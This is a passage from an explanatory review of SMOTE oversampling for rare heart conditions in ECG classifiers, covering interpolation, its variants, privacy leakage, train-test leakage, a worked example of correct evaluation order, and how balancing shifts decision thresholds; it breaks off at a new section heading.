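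With *k* = 2, the neighbours of A are B and C. Suppose the algorithm picks B and draws λ = 0.3. The new PR interval is 100 + 0.3 × (110 − 100) = 103 ms, and the new QRS duration is 130 + 0.3 × (124 − 130) = 128.2 ms. The algorithm adds this artificial patient to the training data as a fifth WPW case, without any examination by a cardiologist.

The choice of neighbours depends on the units. If the developer had entered the PR interval in seconds, differences in it would barely affect the distance, and D would become the nearest neighbour of A. Developers usually put all measurements on a common scale before calculating distances.

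The text of the 2002 paper places the new case on the line between the two real ones, but its pseudocode draws a new random number for every measurement, which could put the case anywhere in the rectangle with A and B at opposite corners. Later accounts, including that of Intharah and colleagues, use a single λ for all of a case's measurements. The difference is minor for two measurements, but for a raw heartbeat of 1,200 voltages, the pseudocode would produce a jagged trace, with each voltage at a different random point between the two beats.

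Chawla and colleagues added at most five artificial cases for each real one, and also randomly removed majority cases. Many later studies instead add artificial cases until the classes are equal. For Altman's WPW detector, that would have taken about 464 artificial recordings for each real one.

### Six choices and three variants

Intharah and colleagues divide the rule into six choices, and SMOTE uses the simplest option for each. Their survey covers 36 variants, most of which change more than one of these choices.

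| Choice | What SMOTE does | Variants that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Which minority cases to start from | All of them, equally | 24 |
| How many new cases each one gets | The same number | 21 |
| Which neighbour to pair it with | Any of the five nearest minority cases | 22 |
| Where to put the new case | Anywhere on the line, with equal probability | 13 |
| What to remove afterwards | Nothing | 12 |
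| When to generate | Once, before training | 8 |

Three variants are especially common:

- Borderline-SMOTE starts only from minority cases for which at least half of the nearest neighbours, but not all, belong to the majority class.
- ADASYN starts from the same cases as SMOTE but creates more new ones around those with many majority neighbours.
- SMOTE-ENN runs SMOTE and then deletes any case, real or artificial, whose label disagrees with most of its nearest neighbours.

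Two of these rules could leave unusual patients underrepresented in the training data. Borderline-SMOTE treats a minority case surrounded entirely by majority cases as noise and creates no artificial patients from it, and SMOTE-ENN may delete it. In a rare heart condition, that case could be a labelling error, but it could also be a patient whose ECG looks almost normal, the kind of patient a classifier tends to miss.

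The choice of SMOTE variant seems to matter little for ranking patients. Intharah and colleagues reran SMOTE and nine simple variants, including ADASYN, on 42 tasks with two strong learners. The median difference between each variant and plain SMOTE was at most 0.002 in both ROC-AUC and PR-AUC.

### Averaging heartbeats

In the WPW example, the artificial patient's PR interval falls between those of two real patients, a value that a real heart could have. Raw ECG signals are harder to interpolate because SMOTE treats each voltage reading as a separate measurement and takes a weighted average of the two beats at each instant.

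Suppose the R wave, the main spike of the QRS complex, reaches 1 millivolt in both beats but comes 60 ms later in one of them. If SMOTE creates a beat halfway between the two, the new beat has two spikes of about half a millivolt each. Neither original beat has this double spike, and a cardiologist might mistake it for a conduction fault.

Developers therefore line the beats up on the R wave first. Saleh and colleagues centred their one-second windows on it. In *MAK-Net*, Zhao, Lai and colleagues (2025) similarly took about 0.4 seconds on each side of the R wave for the MIT-BIH heartbeats. This aligns the R waves but not necessarily the other waves. If the P wave peaks 200 ms before the R wave in one patient and 100 ms before it in another, a synthetic beat halfway between them has two faint P waves. Interpolating the measured P-to-R interval instead would give a single P wave 150 ms before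 the R wave. T waves also become misaligned, because their timing changes with heart rate.

Averaging can also dilute the sign of the disease. Saleh and colleagues used Brugada recordings, some with the diagnostic "type 1" pattern and some with weaker patterns. A beat interpolated between one of each has an intermediate ST segment but is still labelled Brugada. This may be realistic, since the pattern does vary, or the classifier may learn from an example that no expert would call Brugada.

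A subtler problem is that SMOTE reduces noise. Muscle activity and electrical interference differ from one recording to the next, so they partly cancel when SMOTE averages two beats. In an artificial beat halfway between two originals, random noise is about 30% weaker than in either. Since SMOTE smooths only the minority beats, a neural network could in principle learn to associate a clean trace with Brugada syndrome.

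An expert in inherited rhythm disorders judged by eye whether each artificial ECG in the Brugada study was plausible. Saleh and colleagues relied on this because they knew of no recognised objective test. Visual review should catch a double spike, but it is much less likely to reveal that a whole set of beats is too smooth or too uniform.

Chawla and colleagues had already run into a related problem with one of their nine datasets, which came from a simulation of a can being crushed. They oversampled it less than the others. Their interpolation used physical variables and ignored the can's shape, so a new point meant to represent the crushed surface could end up underneath it.

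### More beats from the same patients

Zhao and colleagues used SMOTE to increase the fusion beats in their training data from 483 to 54,171, adding about 111 artificial beats for each real one, though the database still contained 47 people. The share of fusion beats that their network recognised rose from 90.2% to 96.6%, but the test beats came from the same people as the training beats, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would do on a new patient.

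Most artificial beats probably combine two beats from the same patient. The 44 Brugada patients in the training data of Saleh and colleagues supplied an average of 13 or 14 beats each, so the five nearest neighbours of a beat will often be other beats from the same person. In that case, SMOTE produces small variations on the heartbeat of a patient already in the training data.

Even when the neighbour comes from another patient, the artificial case can only lie between the two. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024) point out in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* that SMOTE places every artificial case within the convex hull of the minority class, the smallest region without dents that contains all its real cases. The artificial cases don't fill that region. If the real cases sit near the three corners of a triangle, the artificial ones appear along its edges and leave the middle empty. No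 artificial patient can have a longer PR interval than the longest in the training data, and if one form of Brugada syndrome is absent from the 44 patients, SMOTE cannot create examples of it.

In Altman's data, balancing the 115 WPW recordings available for development would take about 53,000 artificial ones. SMOTE would calculate all of these from the same 115 recordings. With five neighbours per recording, they would lie on at most 575 lines, with an average of more than 90 on each.

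### How the artificial cases are distributed

SMOTE can't add a new form of the disease, and it may also get the proportions of the known forms wrong. Elreedy, Atiya and Kamalov (2024) derived a formula for the density of SMOTE's output, meaning how likely SMOTE is to place a case at each point, so that researchers can compare it with the true density of the minority class. The two densities generally differ, and according to Intharah and colleagues, how much they differ depends on the number of measurements, the number of minority cases and *k*.

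Other results seem more favourable. Kamalov, Sulieman and Pedrycz (2026) prove in *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* that the artificial cases converge to the true minority distribution. Sakho and colleagues prove a similar result, provided that *k* becomes negligible compared with the number of minority cases, *n*. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because convergence describes what happens as the sample grows without limit, and a sample of 44 or 115 patients can be far from that limit.

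SMOTE converges to the right distribution by nearly copying the data, which its inventors set out to avoid. As real cases accumulate, each one's five nearest neighbours move closer, and the lines joining it to them get shorter. Sakho and colleagues prove that, with *k* fixed at 5, each artificial case eventually lands almost on top of the real case it started from.

How soon this happens depends on the number of measurements, *d*. The typical distance between an artificial case and its starting point, relative to the size of the minority region, is on the order of (*k*/*n*)^(1/*d*). With two measurements, this is about 0.2 for 115 cases and 0.02 for 10,000. With ten measurements, it is about 0.7 for 115 cases, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 50 billion cases. The formula leaves out constants, so these figures are only orders of magnitude, but they suggest that near-copying is mainly a problem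 for large samples with few measurements. Developers working on rare heart conditions are more likely to have the opposite problem, in which even a case's nearest neighbours are far from it.

SMOTE also produces too few cases near the edge of the minority region. A new case always lies between two real ones, so SMOTE can create an artificial WPW patient with a QRS duration of 111 ms only if a real patient has a duration of 111 ms or less. Sakho and colleagues prove that, for a ball-shaped minority region, the density of artificial cases falls to zero at the boundary even when the true density does not. This could matter for diagnosis because patients with the mildest signs may well lie at the edge nearest to healthy people. The strip with too few cases is very thin when *n* is large and *k* is 5. Raising *k* makes the artificial cases more varied but widens the strip. When Sakho and colleagues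 chose *k* separately for each dataset, their classifiers did not consistently improve.

*Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (Ahmad, Mousavi Kalan and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on how far a classifier's average error on artificial cases can differ from its expected error on true minority cases. Guarantees of this kind usually weaken as the number of real cases shrinks, so they give little reassurance to a developer with 44 patients.

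### Too many measurements

According to Intharah and colleagues' summary, Blagus and Lusa found in 2013 that SMOTE mostly performed poorly on data with very many measurements per case. The artificial cases had the same average as the real ones but varied less, and they were correlated with each other. For most classifiers, SMOTE did not reduce the bias towards the majority class, and randomly removing majority cases worked better. The exception was a classifier that itself relies on nearest neighbours, which benefited only after the researchers had reduced the number of measurements.

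SMOTE's artificial patients vary less than real ones because each is a weighted average of two real patients. With enough measurements per patient, a case's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than any other minority case, so the two are almost like independent draws. A randomly weighted average of two independent draws has, on average, two thirds of the original variance. The artificial patients therefore tend to lie closer to the middle of the class, which makes the disease look more uniform than it is.

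Intharah and colleagues also describe a 2026 analysis by Xia and Klusowski, in which SMOTE does worse than plain copying once the number of measurements is moderately high.

A raw Brugada beat has about 1,200 voltages, while half of the datasets in the SMOTE literature whose size is known have nine or fewer measurements per record. Only one of the 37 methods in the survey, counting SMOTE itself, generates time series. The raw count exaggerates the difficulty, because neighbouring voltages are strongly related and a heartbeat varies in far fewer independent ways. Still, results from datasets with so few measurements are weak evidence that SMOTE will work on raw ECGs. The case for SMOTE is stronger when it interpolates a few measurements, such as intervals and wave heights, because a value between two real ones has a clear meaning.

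### Artificial patients who look healthy

SMOTE does not use the majority class when it draws a line between two minority cases, so the line can pass through a region where most cases are healthy. This is most likely when a condition takes several forms. In WPW, the delta wave can point up or down in a given lead, depending on where the extra strand of muscle lies. If SMOTE creates a case halfway between an upward and a downward delta wave of equal size, the two waves cancel. The artificial case then looks closer to normal in that lead, but SMOTE labels it WPW.

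Such pairings are unavoidable when there are too few cases. If only four recordings in the training data have a downward delta wave, each has just three possible neighbours of the same kind, so at least two of its five neighbours must come from the other group.

*Stop Oversampling for Class Imbalance Learning* (2022), a critical review by Hassanat and colleagues, tests how often artificial cases resemble the wrong class. The researchers hid some majority cases, ran several common oversampling methods on the remaining data, and compared the artificial minority cases with the hidden ones. The artificial cases were often closer to a hidden majority case than to any real minority case. They conclude that developers should stop oversampling altogether.

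The evidence is too limited to support such a broad conclusion. Intharah and colleagues rate it as limited because it comes from a few datasets and one follow-up on medical data by the same group. The test is also hard to interpret without a comparison. When healthy people outnumber patients by hundreds to one, a real patient with mild WPW may also have a healthy person as the nearest match. It would be fairer to compare the artificial cases with real minority cases, held back in the same way, and count how often each kind falls closest to a majority case. If the artificial cases did this much more often, the interpolation would be at fault.

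Only 6 of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues examined checked the resampled data directly. The rest judged it by a classifier's scores. Those scores can improve even when the artificial cases are poor, because cases placed among healthy people make a classifier more likely to report the condition.

### Releasing the data

SMOTE is a bad choice for hospitals that hope to share artificial patients more freely than real ones, because its output reveals the real cases it started from. Every artificial case lies on a straight line between two real patients, so when there are many artificial cases, someone can trace the lines back to the real patients at their ends.

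Ganev, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *SMOTE and Mirrors*, showed that an attacker can exploit this with only the released dataset and the knowledge that SMOTE produced it. They tested eight standard datasets, none of them ECGs. When a release mixed real and artificial cases, they could tell the two apart almost perfectly. When it contained only artificial cases, they recovered 85% of the real minority records on average, and every record they reconstructed was genuine. The share recovered rose with the imbalance and reached 100% once the majority outnumbered the minority by about 20 to 1, far below the 471 to 1 in Altman's pooled archive.

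A recovered record contains measurements but no name. Because few people have a rare diagnosis, someone who already knows a patient's age or some test results might still recognise that patient's record.

A common privacy check, which measures how far each artificial record is from the nearest real one, largely failed to detect the problem. Variants that also interpolate along lines, such as Borderline-SMOTE and ADASYN, have the same weakness. Some other variants spread new cases over a region. This would probably defeat these particular attacks, but Ganev and colleagues expect those variants to leak information in other ways.

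Releasing the classifier but not the data reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Ganev and colleagues also tried to infer from a classifier's predictions whether a particular minority record had been in its training data. These attempts had an average AUC of 0.58 for classifiers trained on real data alone and 0.68 for those trained after SMOTE, compared with 0.5 for guessing. SMOTE uses each minority record to make many artificial ones, so each record has more influence on the classifier.

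Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature for privacy studies and found no comparable test on ECGs. Raw recordings could differ in practice, for example if a hospital rounds or filters the signals before release. Until someone tests that, a hospital should protect SMOTE-generated ECGs as carefully as the recordings they came from.

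## Keeping test patients real and separate

A test set represents the patients a classifier will be used on after training, so it must contain only real patients whose data played no part in training. Developers commonly break this rule by putting beats from one patient in both the training and test sets, oversampling before splitting the data, or including artificial cases in the test set. The first two are forms of leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training process. Artificial test cases distort the score even without leakage.

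### Beats from one patient on both sides

Suppose a developer has 13 beats from each Brugada patient, about the average in the training data of Saleh and colleagues, and randomly assigns each beat to the training set (80%) or the test set (20%). All 13 of a patient's beats would land in the same set only about 5% of the time, so nearly every patient in the test set would also be in the training set. A classifier can then label a test beat correctly because it resembles other beats from the same patient, but it would have no earlier beats from a new patient to match.

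The remedy is a patient-level split, which puts all of a patient's beats in either the training set or the test set. In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared this with a random split of beats, using the MIT-BIH heartbeats and an older neural network design. With the patient-level split, the network recognised 9.7% of supraventricular beats (early beats that start above the ventricles) and 0.5% of fusion beats, or about 2 of the 388 in the test set. With the random split, it recognised 90.0% of supraventricular beats and 87.5% of fusion beats.

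Fusion beats are hard for better systems too. Li and colleagues' own system, which combines a language model with ECG measurement tools, labelled 354 of the 388 fusion beats as normal under the patient-level split. The 96.6% that Zhao and colleagues reached with SMOTE can be compared with the 87.5% here because both results come from splits that mixed patients.

The gap is smaller for more common rhythms but still large enough to matter. *Multiscale Feature Enhancement and Bidirectional Temporal Dependency Networks for Arrhythmia Classification* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one network's accuracy was 98.55% with patients mixed across the training and test sets, and 89.85% with patients separated. The share of premature ventricular beats it missed rose from under 1% to about 23% (recall fell from 0.99 to 0.77). The abstract gives only the higher accuracy figure.

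Patient overlap probably doesn't explain all of that fall, because the patient-level split also left fewer examples to train on (3,899 premature ventricular beats instead of 5,692). But the split may not have fully separated the patients. More than half of the data came from a Brazilian archive that Yang and colleagues describe as 18 numbered records, which they divided into odd and even. Those records supplied 154,677 ECG sequences, so each must contain ECGs from many people, and Yang and colleagues don't rule out that one person has ECGs in two of them.

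Even the standard split of the MIT-BIH database puts one patient in both the training and test sets. De Chazal and colleagues proposed the split, starting from odd and even record numbers and then swapping some records to even out the classes between the two sets. Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* that records 201 and 202 come from the same patient but are in different sets. The effect on scores is probably slight, since only two of the 44 recordings are involved.

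Silva and colleagues examined 122 studies of ECG classifiers published from 2017 to 2024 and found that only 37 (30.3%) kept training and test patients separate. They chose mainly the most cited studies, so the figure may not hold for the rest of the literature. In one study that reported both kinds of split, precision fell from 98.83% with patients mixed to 48.25% with patients separated. Sensitivity fell much less, from 96.97% to 90.90%, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the decline.

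Training on a patient's own beats is sometimes legitimate. Silva and colleagues describe a wearable monitor whose developers combined a general set of ECGs with five minutes from the wearer. This is reasonable if a technician can label those five minutes and the monitor is then used to detect later changes. It doesn't help diagnose an inherited condition such as Brugada syndrome, because anyone who can label a patient's earlier beats as Brugada already has the diagnosis.

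### Oversampling before the split

SMOTE builds each artificial case from two real ones. If a developer runs it on the whole dataset and then puts 30% of the records in the test set, each real case has a 30% chance of going there. The chance that at least one of the two does is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, so about half of the artificial cases in the training set would be built using a test patient's record.

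If SMOTE makes five artificial cases for each real one, each real case in the test set is an end point of ten artificial cases on average, and about seven of those go into the training set. Some lie very close to the test patient, because SMOTE picks a random position along the line between two real cases. The classifier has then trained on near-copies of the test patient, all with the correct label.

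Simply copying minority cases before the split leaks test data even more directly, since exact duplicates of a test patient can end up in the training set. Randomly removing majority cases before the split creates no copies, but it changes the mix of classes in the test set.

Splitting the data by patient after oversampling cannot repair the damage. An artificial beat may be made from the beats of two patients, and if one patient is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the artificial beat does not belong in either.

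### A test set balanced with artificial cases

If developers oversample before splitting the data, the test set usually ends up balanced too. Some balance the test set separately, perhaps because they think a fair test needs equal classes. Either way, the resulting precision and F1 apply to a population in which half the people have the condition.

The table shows the results a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would get on a balanced test set of 2,000 people and on 100,000 people at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

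| | Balanced test set | Prevalence of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,000 | 100 |
| Found | 800 | 80 |
| Missed | 200 | 20 |
| False alarms | 50 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 94% | 1.6% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 95.0% |

The same classifier misses one patient in five in both columns. Only the prevalence differs, but precision and F1 fall sharply while accuracy rises.

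Testing on 1,000 real patients and 1,000 healthy volunteers would give the same misleading precision. The sensitivity and specificity would still be valid, though, and anyone could use them to recalculate precision for another prevalence. With artificial patients, the sensitivity is doubtful too, because SMOTE creates too few cases near the edge of the class.

Artificial test cases also make a result look far more certain than it is. If a test includes 14 real patients, roughly the number of WPW recordings Altman held back, and a classifier finds 11 of them, its sensitivity is 79%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 95%. If SMOTE first expands the 14 patients to 1,000 cases and the classifier finds 800, the usual formula gives an interval of about 78% to 82%, even though the test still includes only 14 real patients.

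### A 99% accuracy and its re-analysis

In *Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* (2024), Iacobescu and colleagues reported 99% accuracy in detecting heart disease from answers to a large American health survey. Their best program was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a person according to the most similar people in the training data. About 8% of the 306,939 people in the data had heart disease. The researchers balanced the data with SMOTE-ENN, which brought the total to 472,485 records, and then split these into a training set (70%) and a test set (30%).

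If SMOTE was used at its usual setting, which makes the two classes equal, it would have added about 258,000 artificial people with heart disease to roughly 25,000 real ones. The cleaning step would then have deleted about 92,000 records to reach the published total. So around nine in ten of the people with heart disease in the test set were probably artificial. The cleaning step also tends to delete the hard cases, and here it ran before the test.

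Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, rebuilt this procedure from the same survey and the same 18 measurements. They then ran two corrected versions that split the data first. One applied SMOTE-ENN to the training data only, and the other randomly removed healthy people from the training data. The table gives the accuracy of four kinds of classifier.

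| Classifier | Published | Rebuilt: SMOTE-ENN, then split | Corrected: split, then SMOTE-ENN | Corrected: split, then undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The nearest-neighbour classifier no longer performed best once the data were split before oversampling. Iacobescu and colleagues had used an automatic search to set the number of neighbours, and the result was two, which Eltawil and colleagues consider suspiciously low for such a large dataset. A classifier that compares a patient with only the two most similar records benefits greatly if one of them is a near-copy of that patient's record. Leakage can affect the design of a classifier as well as its score, because the search selects the settings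 that make the best use of the copies.

In the re-analysis, the rebuilt nearest-neighbour classifier reached 0.92, and the seven-point gap from the published 0.99 is unexplained. More importantly, the correction both removed the leak and restored the natural mix of classes in the test set, with 8% of people having heart disease instead of roughly half. It is therefore unclear how much each change affected the scores.

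Changing the mix of patients in the test set can change accuracy even when the classifier stays the same. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity on a balanced test set, but specificity has 92% of the weight on the corrected one. A classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% would have an accuracy of 87.5% on the balanced set and 81% on the corrected one.

The results for logistic regression suggest that near-copies explain only part of the fall. This method fits a weighted sum of the measurements to all the records, so it can hardly memorise individual people. Yet its accuracy fell by 17 points between the rebuilt and corrected SMOTE-ENN versions, compared with 15 points for the nearest-neighbour classifier. The new class mix and the return of the hard cases are more likely causes.

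Accuracy is also the wrong measure for judging the corrected classifiers. A program that classified everyone as free of heart disease would be about 92% accurate on the corrected test set, better than all eight corrected results in the table. An accuracy of 0.77 is possible with any sensitivity from 0 to 100%, as long as specificity is between 75% and 84%. Eltawil and colleagues did not publish the sensitivities, so their table shows that the 99% was unrealistic but not how many people with heart disease each program would detect.

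A cleaner experiment would set aside one group of real people, train the same classifier with and without their data, and compare sensitivity and specificity on that group. Any difference would then be due to leakage alone.

### Premature births and lung cancer

Research on premature birth provides evidence that does not depend on the class mix. Vandewiele and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce 11 studies that predicted premature birth from the electrical activity of the uterus. Nieto-del-Amor, Prats-Boluda and colleagues (2022) summarise the results in *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth*. When SMOTE was applied before the data were split, the reproduced programs had a ROC-AUC between 0.85 and 0.99, close to the published values. When SMOTE was applied only to the training data, with the same measurements and algorithms, ROC-AUC was below 0.65.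 Guessing would give 0.5.

Most of the apparent ability to predict premature birth disappeared. The change in class mix cannot explain the fall in ROC-AUC, because prevalence does not affect that measure. Some of the fall may be due to artificial test cases that were easier than real ones, but those cases also result from oversampling before the test set is separated.

Correct oversampling does not rule out other leaks, and the study by Nieto-del-Amor and colleagues seems to have one. They had 326 recordings, 51 from premature births, with 227 measurements each. They reached a ROC-AUC of 0.945 after an automatic search for the most useful measurements. The search used the average result over 200 random divisions of the data into training, validation and test parts. A recording in the test part of one division would have been in the validation part of about 32 others. Every test recording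 was apparently used to choose the measurements, so the 0.945 is probably too high as well.

In radiomics, which extracts measurements from medical scans, Demircioğlu (2024) stated the main finding in the title: *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*. In *Monte Carlo Gradient Boosted Trees for Cancer Staging*, Eley, Hlaing and colleagues (2025) compared using SMOTE before and after the split on scans of 398 lung cancer patients, although they were not trying to expose an error. They repeated each version 100 times. For sorting patients into three stages with a reduced set of measurements, average accuracy was 89.98% with SMOTE before the split and 76.10% with SMOTE after it.

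About 70% of these patients had advanced cancer, so always answering "advanced" would score about 70% on the untouched test sets and 33% on the balanced ones. The improvement over these baselines is much smaller when the steps are done in the correct order.

Another clue is that the classifier did better with three stages than with two when SMOTE came first. Sorting patients into three stages should be harder, and with the correct order it was, at 76% against 81%. The three-stage version probably did better with SMOTE first because it had more artificial patients, and so more near-copies, which make classification easier. Balancing three classes of 277 makes 433 of 831 cases artificial (52%), while balancing two classes makes 156 of 554 artificial (28%).

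Eley and colleagues acknowledge that applying SMOTE before the split risks leakage, yet they call it "superior for balanced learning" and suggest that it may suit exploratory work. They also mistakenly treat the lower sensitivity with the correct order, splitting first, as a drawback of that order. The lower sensitivity is the better estimate of how many advanced cancers the program would recognise in new patients, and applying SMOTE first would not help it recognise more.

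### How common the errors are

Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of studies that use SMOTE or similar methods oversample before splitting the data into training and test sets. For their November 2026 audit, they identified 14,738 such studies from all fields, drew a random sample of 300 and chose 150 of those for full reading. AI systems read the ones the researchers could obtain, following written rules, and the researchers checked a sample of the results. Medicine was the largest field in the full sample, with 37% of the studies.

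Of the 110 applications they read in full:

- 41 resampled only the training data, 46 resampled before the split, and 23 did not give enough detail to tell.
- 46 calculated their results on test data that had itself been resampled. This is a separate count, and the two groups of 46 need not be the same studies.
- 92 reported accuracy, and 55 compared the classifier with the same model trained without resampling.
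- 6 tested the classifier on data from another source.
- None tested it prospectively, on new cases as they arrived, and none reported results from actual use.

The 37% estimate is lower than 46 out of 110 because the researchers weighted the results by period, and most applications are recent. Its 95% confidence interval is 25.6% to 48.4%. The true share of studies with the error could well be higher, since some of the 23 unclear studies probably made it too. The researchers could not obtain another 34 papers, which may differ from the rest.

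Since 2024, 21 of 39 studies have stated that they resampled only the training data, up from 10 of 42 in the previous three years. But 13 of those 39 still resampled before separating out the test data, about the same share as before 2021 (11 of 29), so Intharah and colleagues see no clear trend in how often studies make this error. They also searched the medical literature for studies that compared the two orders directly and found eight. Resampling first inflated the results in all of them.

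The errors can also occur together. Silva and colleagues describe a small network for portable devices. Its developers copied rare beats until both the training and validation data were balanced, and they did not split the data by patient. They reported sensitivity and specificity above 99% for every class of beat. Given what Li and colleagues found for fusion beats, these results are very unlikely to hold for new patients.

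### The correct order of work

The data should first be split by patient into training and test sets, and every later step should be fitted using only the training set. The example procedure below uses 100 patients with a rare condition and any number of people without it.

1. **Link all data to patients.** Give every beat and recording a patient identifier. If an archive has no identifiers, search it for duplicates and keep the whole archive on one side of the split.
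2. **Set aside the test patients.** Choose 20 of the 100 patients at random, together with a fifth of the people without the condition, and do not use any of them until step 7. This keeps the class mix of the original data.
3. **Divide the remaining patients into five groups, or folds.** Each fold gets 16 of the 80 patients with the condition. In cross-validation, the developer trains on four folds, checks the result on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has had its turn.
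4. **Prepare the data within each round.** Work out the scaling and choose the measurements from the four training folds, then apply the same choices to the fifth. Only now run SMOTE, on the training folds alone. It will work from 64 real patients, and it has to run afresh in every round.
5. **Check on real patients.** The fifth fold keeps its 16 real patients and its natural class mix, without any artificial cases.
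6. **Choose the settings.** Use the results from the five rounds to decide on the algorithm, the amount of oversampling (including none) and the decision threshold. Then train the chosen version on all 80 patients, again with SMOTE on the training data only.
7. **Test once.** Run the finished classifier on the 20 test patients and report how many it found. A developer who goes back to change the settings after seeing this result has turned the test set into another validation set.

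Li and colleagues followed much the same order. They separated the test patients first, then held back a tenth of the training patients to set the confidence threshold that determined when their system would use additional measurements. They kept the same threshold for the test.

Nested cross-validation makes better use of scarce patients than a single test set of 20. The developer repeats the whole procedure five times, each time testing on a different fifth of the patients and carrying out steps 3 to 6 from scratch within the other four fifths. Each of the 100 patients is therefore tested exactly once. But this produces five slightly different classifiers, so the result describes the method of building them rather than any single classifier.

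The pipeline tool in imbalanced-learn, the usual Python library for SMOTE, can prevent some of these mistakes by applying oversampling during training and skipping it during testing. It does not track which beats belong to which patient, so the developer also has to choose a splitting method that keeps each patient's beats together.

### How a reader can spot the errors

Authors rarely admit to leakage, but the description of the methods and the published counts often reveal it.

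| Error | In the description of the methods | In the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on both sides | A random split of beats, segments or recordings, with no count of patients in each set | Very high recall for a class that is difficult in patient-level studies, such as fusion beats |
| Oversampling before the split | Balancing comes before the split in the text or the flow diagram | Training and test sets divide up an enlarged total, as with the 472,485 survey records |
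| Artificial cases in the test set | A "balanced dataset" that the authors then divide | Equal classes in the test set, or more rare cases than the original data could supply |

Counting the rare cases in a test set is often the quickest way to check whether it was oversampled. The MIT-BIH database contains 803 fusion beats, so a random 20% of it should have about 160. If a published confusion matrix has several thousand fusion beats, most of them are copies or artificial.

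Even without a confusion table, a reader can work out the class mix of the test set from sensitivity, specificity and precision:

odds of having the condition in the test set = [precision / (1 − precision)] × [(1 − specificity) / sensitivity]

For the classifier with a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 94.1%, the odds that a positive result was correct are about 16 (0.941/0.059). Multiplying these by the false positive rate divided by the sensitivity (0.05/0.80 = 0.0625) gives odds of 1 that a test case had the condition, so half of the test cases had it. If the original data had 1 case in 1,000, the researchers must have balanced or enriched the test set, whether or not they mention it.

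Patient overlap between the training and test sets is harder to detect from the numbers alone, because a random split of real beats leaves the totals and the class mix unchanged. The best evidence of whether patients overlap is a list of the patients or record numbers in each set, or the code that made the split. Without either, a near-perfect score for a rare class is weak evidence that the classifier would detect that class in new patients.

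## What oversampling changes when it is applied correctly

If a developer splits the data by patient, oversamples only the training set and tests the program on real patients, any increase in the number of test patients correctly found to have the condition is real. The program may have become better at ranking patients, giving those with the condition higher scores relative to everyone else. Or it may rank patients as before but report the condition more readily, because oversampling made the condition more common in its training data. Then false alarms rise along with sensitivity, and the developer could have achieved the same result without artificial patients by lowering the decision threshold.

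### Two programs with the same ranking

Suppose a program gives every ECG a score. Among people without the condition, the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among people with it, the scores are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 2. One person in 100 has the condition.

At a score of *x*, the curve for patients is e^(2*x* − 2) times as high as the curve for everyone else. This number is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying it by the odds of having the condition before the test, 1 to 99, gives the odds for a person with that score:

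odds = e^(2*x* − 2) / 99

A program trained on the original data reports the condition when the odds of having it exceed 1, which happens at scores above 3.30. About 10% of patients with the condition score that high. In balanced training data, the odds before the test are 1 to 1 instead of 1 to 99, so the odds after the test exceed 1 at any score above 1.00, midway between the two means. About 84% of patients with the condition score above 1.00.

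The table gives the results for 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition. The middle column uses five artificial cases for each real one, the most that Chawla and colleagues added in 2002. All the figures are based on the assumption that artificial cases have the same score distribution as real patients, which SMOTE does not guarantee.

| | Original data | Five artificial cases per real one | Balanced classes |
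|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to report the condition | 3.30 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| Patients found, of 100 | 10 | 34 | 84 |
| False alarms | 5 | 81 | 1,571 |
| Precision | 67% | 30% | 5% |
| F1 for the condition | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Macro F1 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| G-mean | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Each person's score is the same in every column, so ROC-AUC stays at 0.92. The operating point, the pair of sensitivity and specificity at which the program works, does change. G-mean rises from each column to the next because, for two curves of equal width, it is highest when the threshold is midway between their means. Intharah and colleagues point out that balancing the training data moves a program's threshold to that midpoint. This partly explains why new oversampling methods look best when measured by G-mean.

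### When macro F1 rises and when it falls

As the threshold drops, F1 in the table first rises and then falls, because each drop flags a new group of patients with a smaller share of true cases. In this example, F1 peaks at about 0.32, where the threshold is near 2.5 and the program finds 32 patients. Adding five artificial cases per real one brings the program close to this peak, and full balancing takes it far past the peak.

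Two programs with the same F1 can therefore miss very different numbers of patients. At a threshold of 1.52, the program would find 68 of the 100 patients and raise about 640 false alarms. Its F1 would be 0.17, the same as for the program trained on the original data, which finds 10 patients.

Whether balancing raises macro F1 also depends on how good the program was to begin with. Suppose the prevalence is 10% and the two curves are one standard deviation apart. Trained on the original data, the program finds about 4% of patients and has a macro F1 of 0.52. Balancing raises its sensitivity to 69% and its macro F1 to 0.56. If the curves are two standard deviations apart, balancing raises sensitivity from 46% to 84%, but macro F1 falls from 0.76 to 0.71. The stronger program had already found many of the patients with few false alarms, so balancing adds more false alarms for each extra patient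 found.

A higher macro F1 after oversampling does not by itself show that the program ranks patients better. A lower macro F1 does not show whether the program misses more diagnoses either, since sensitivity rose in both of these cases.

### Lowering the threshold instead

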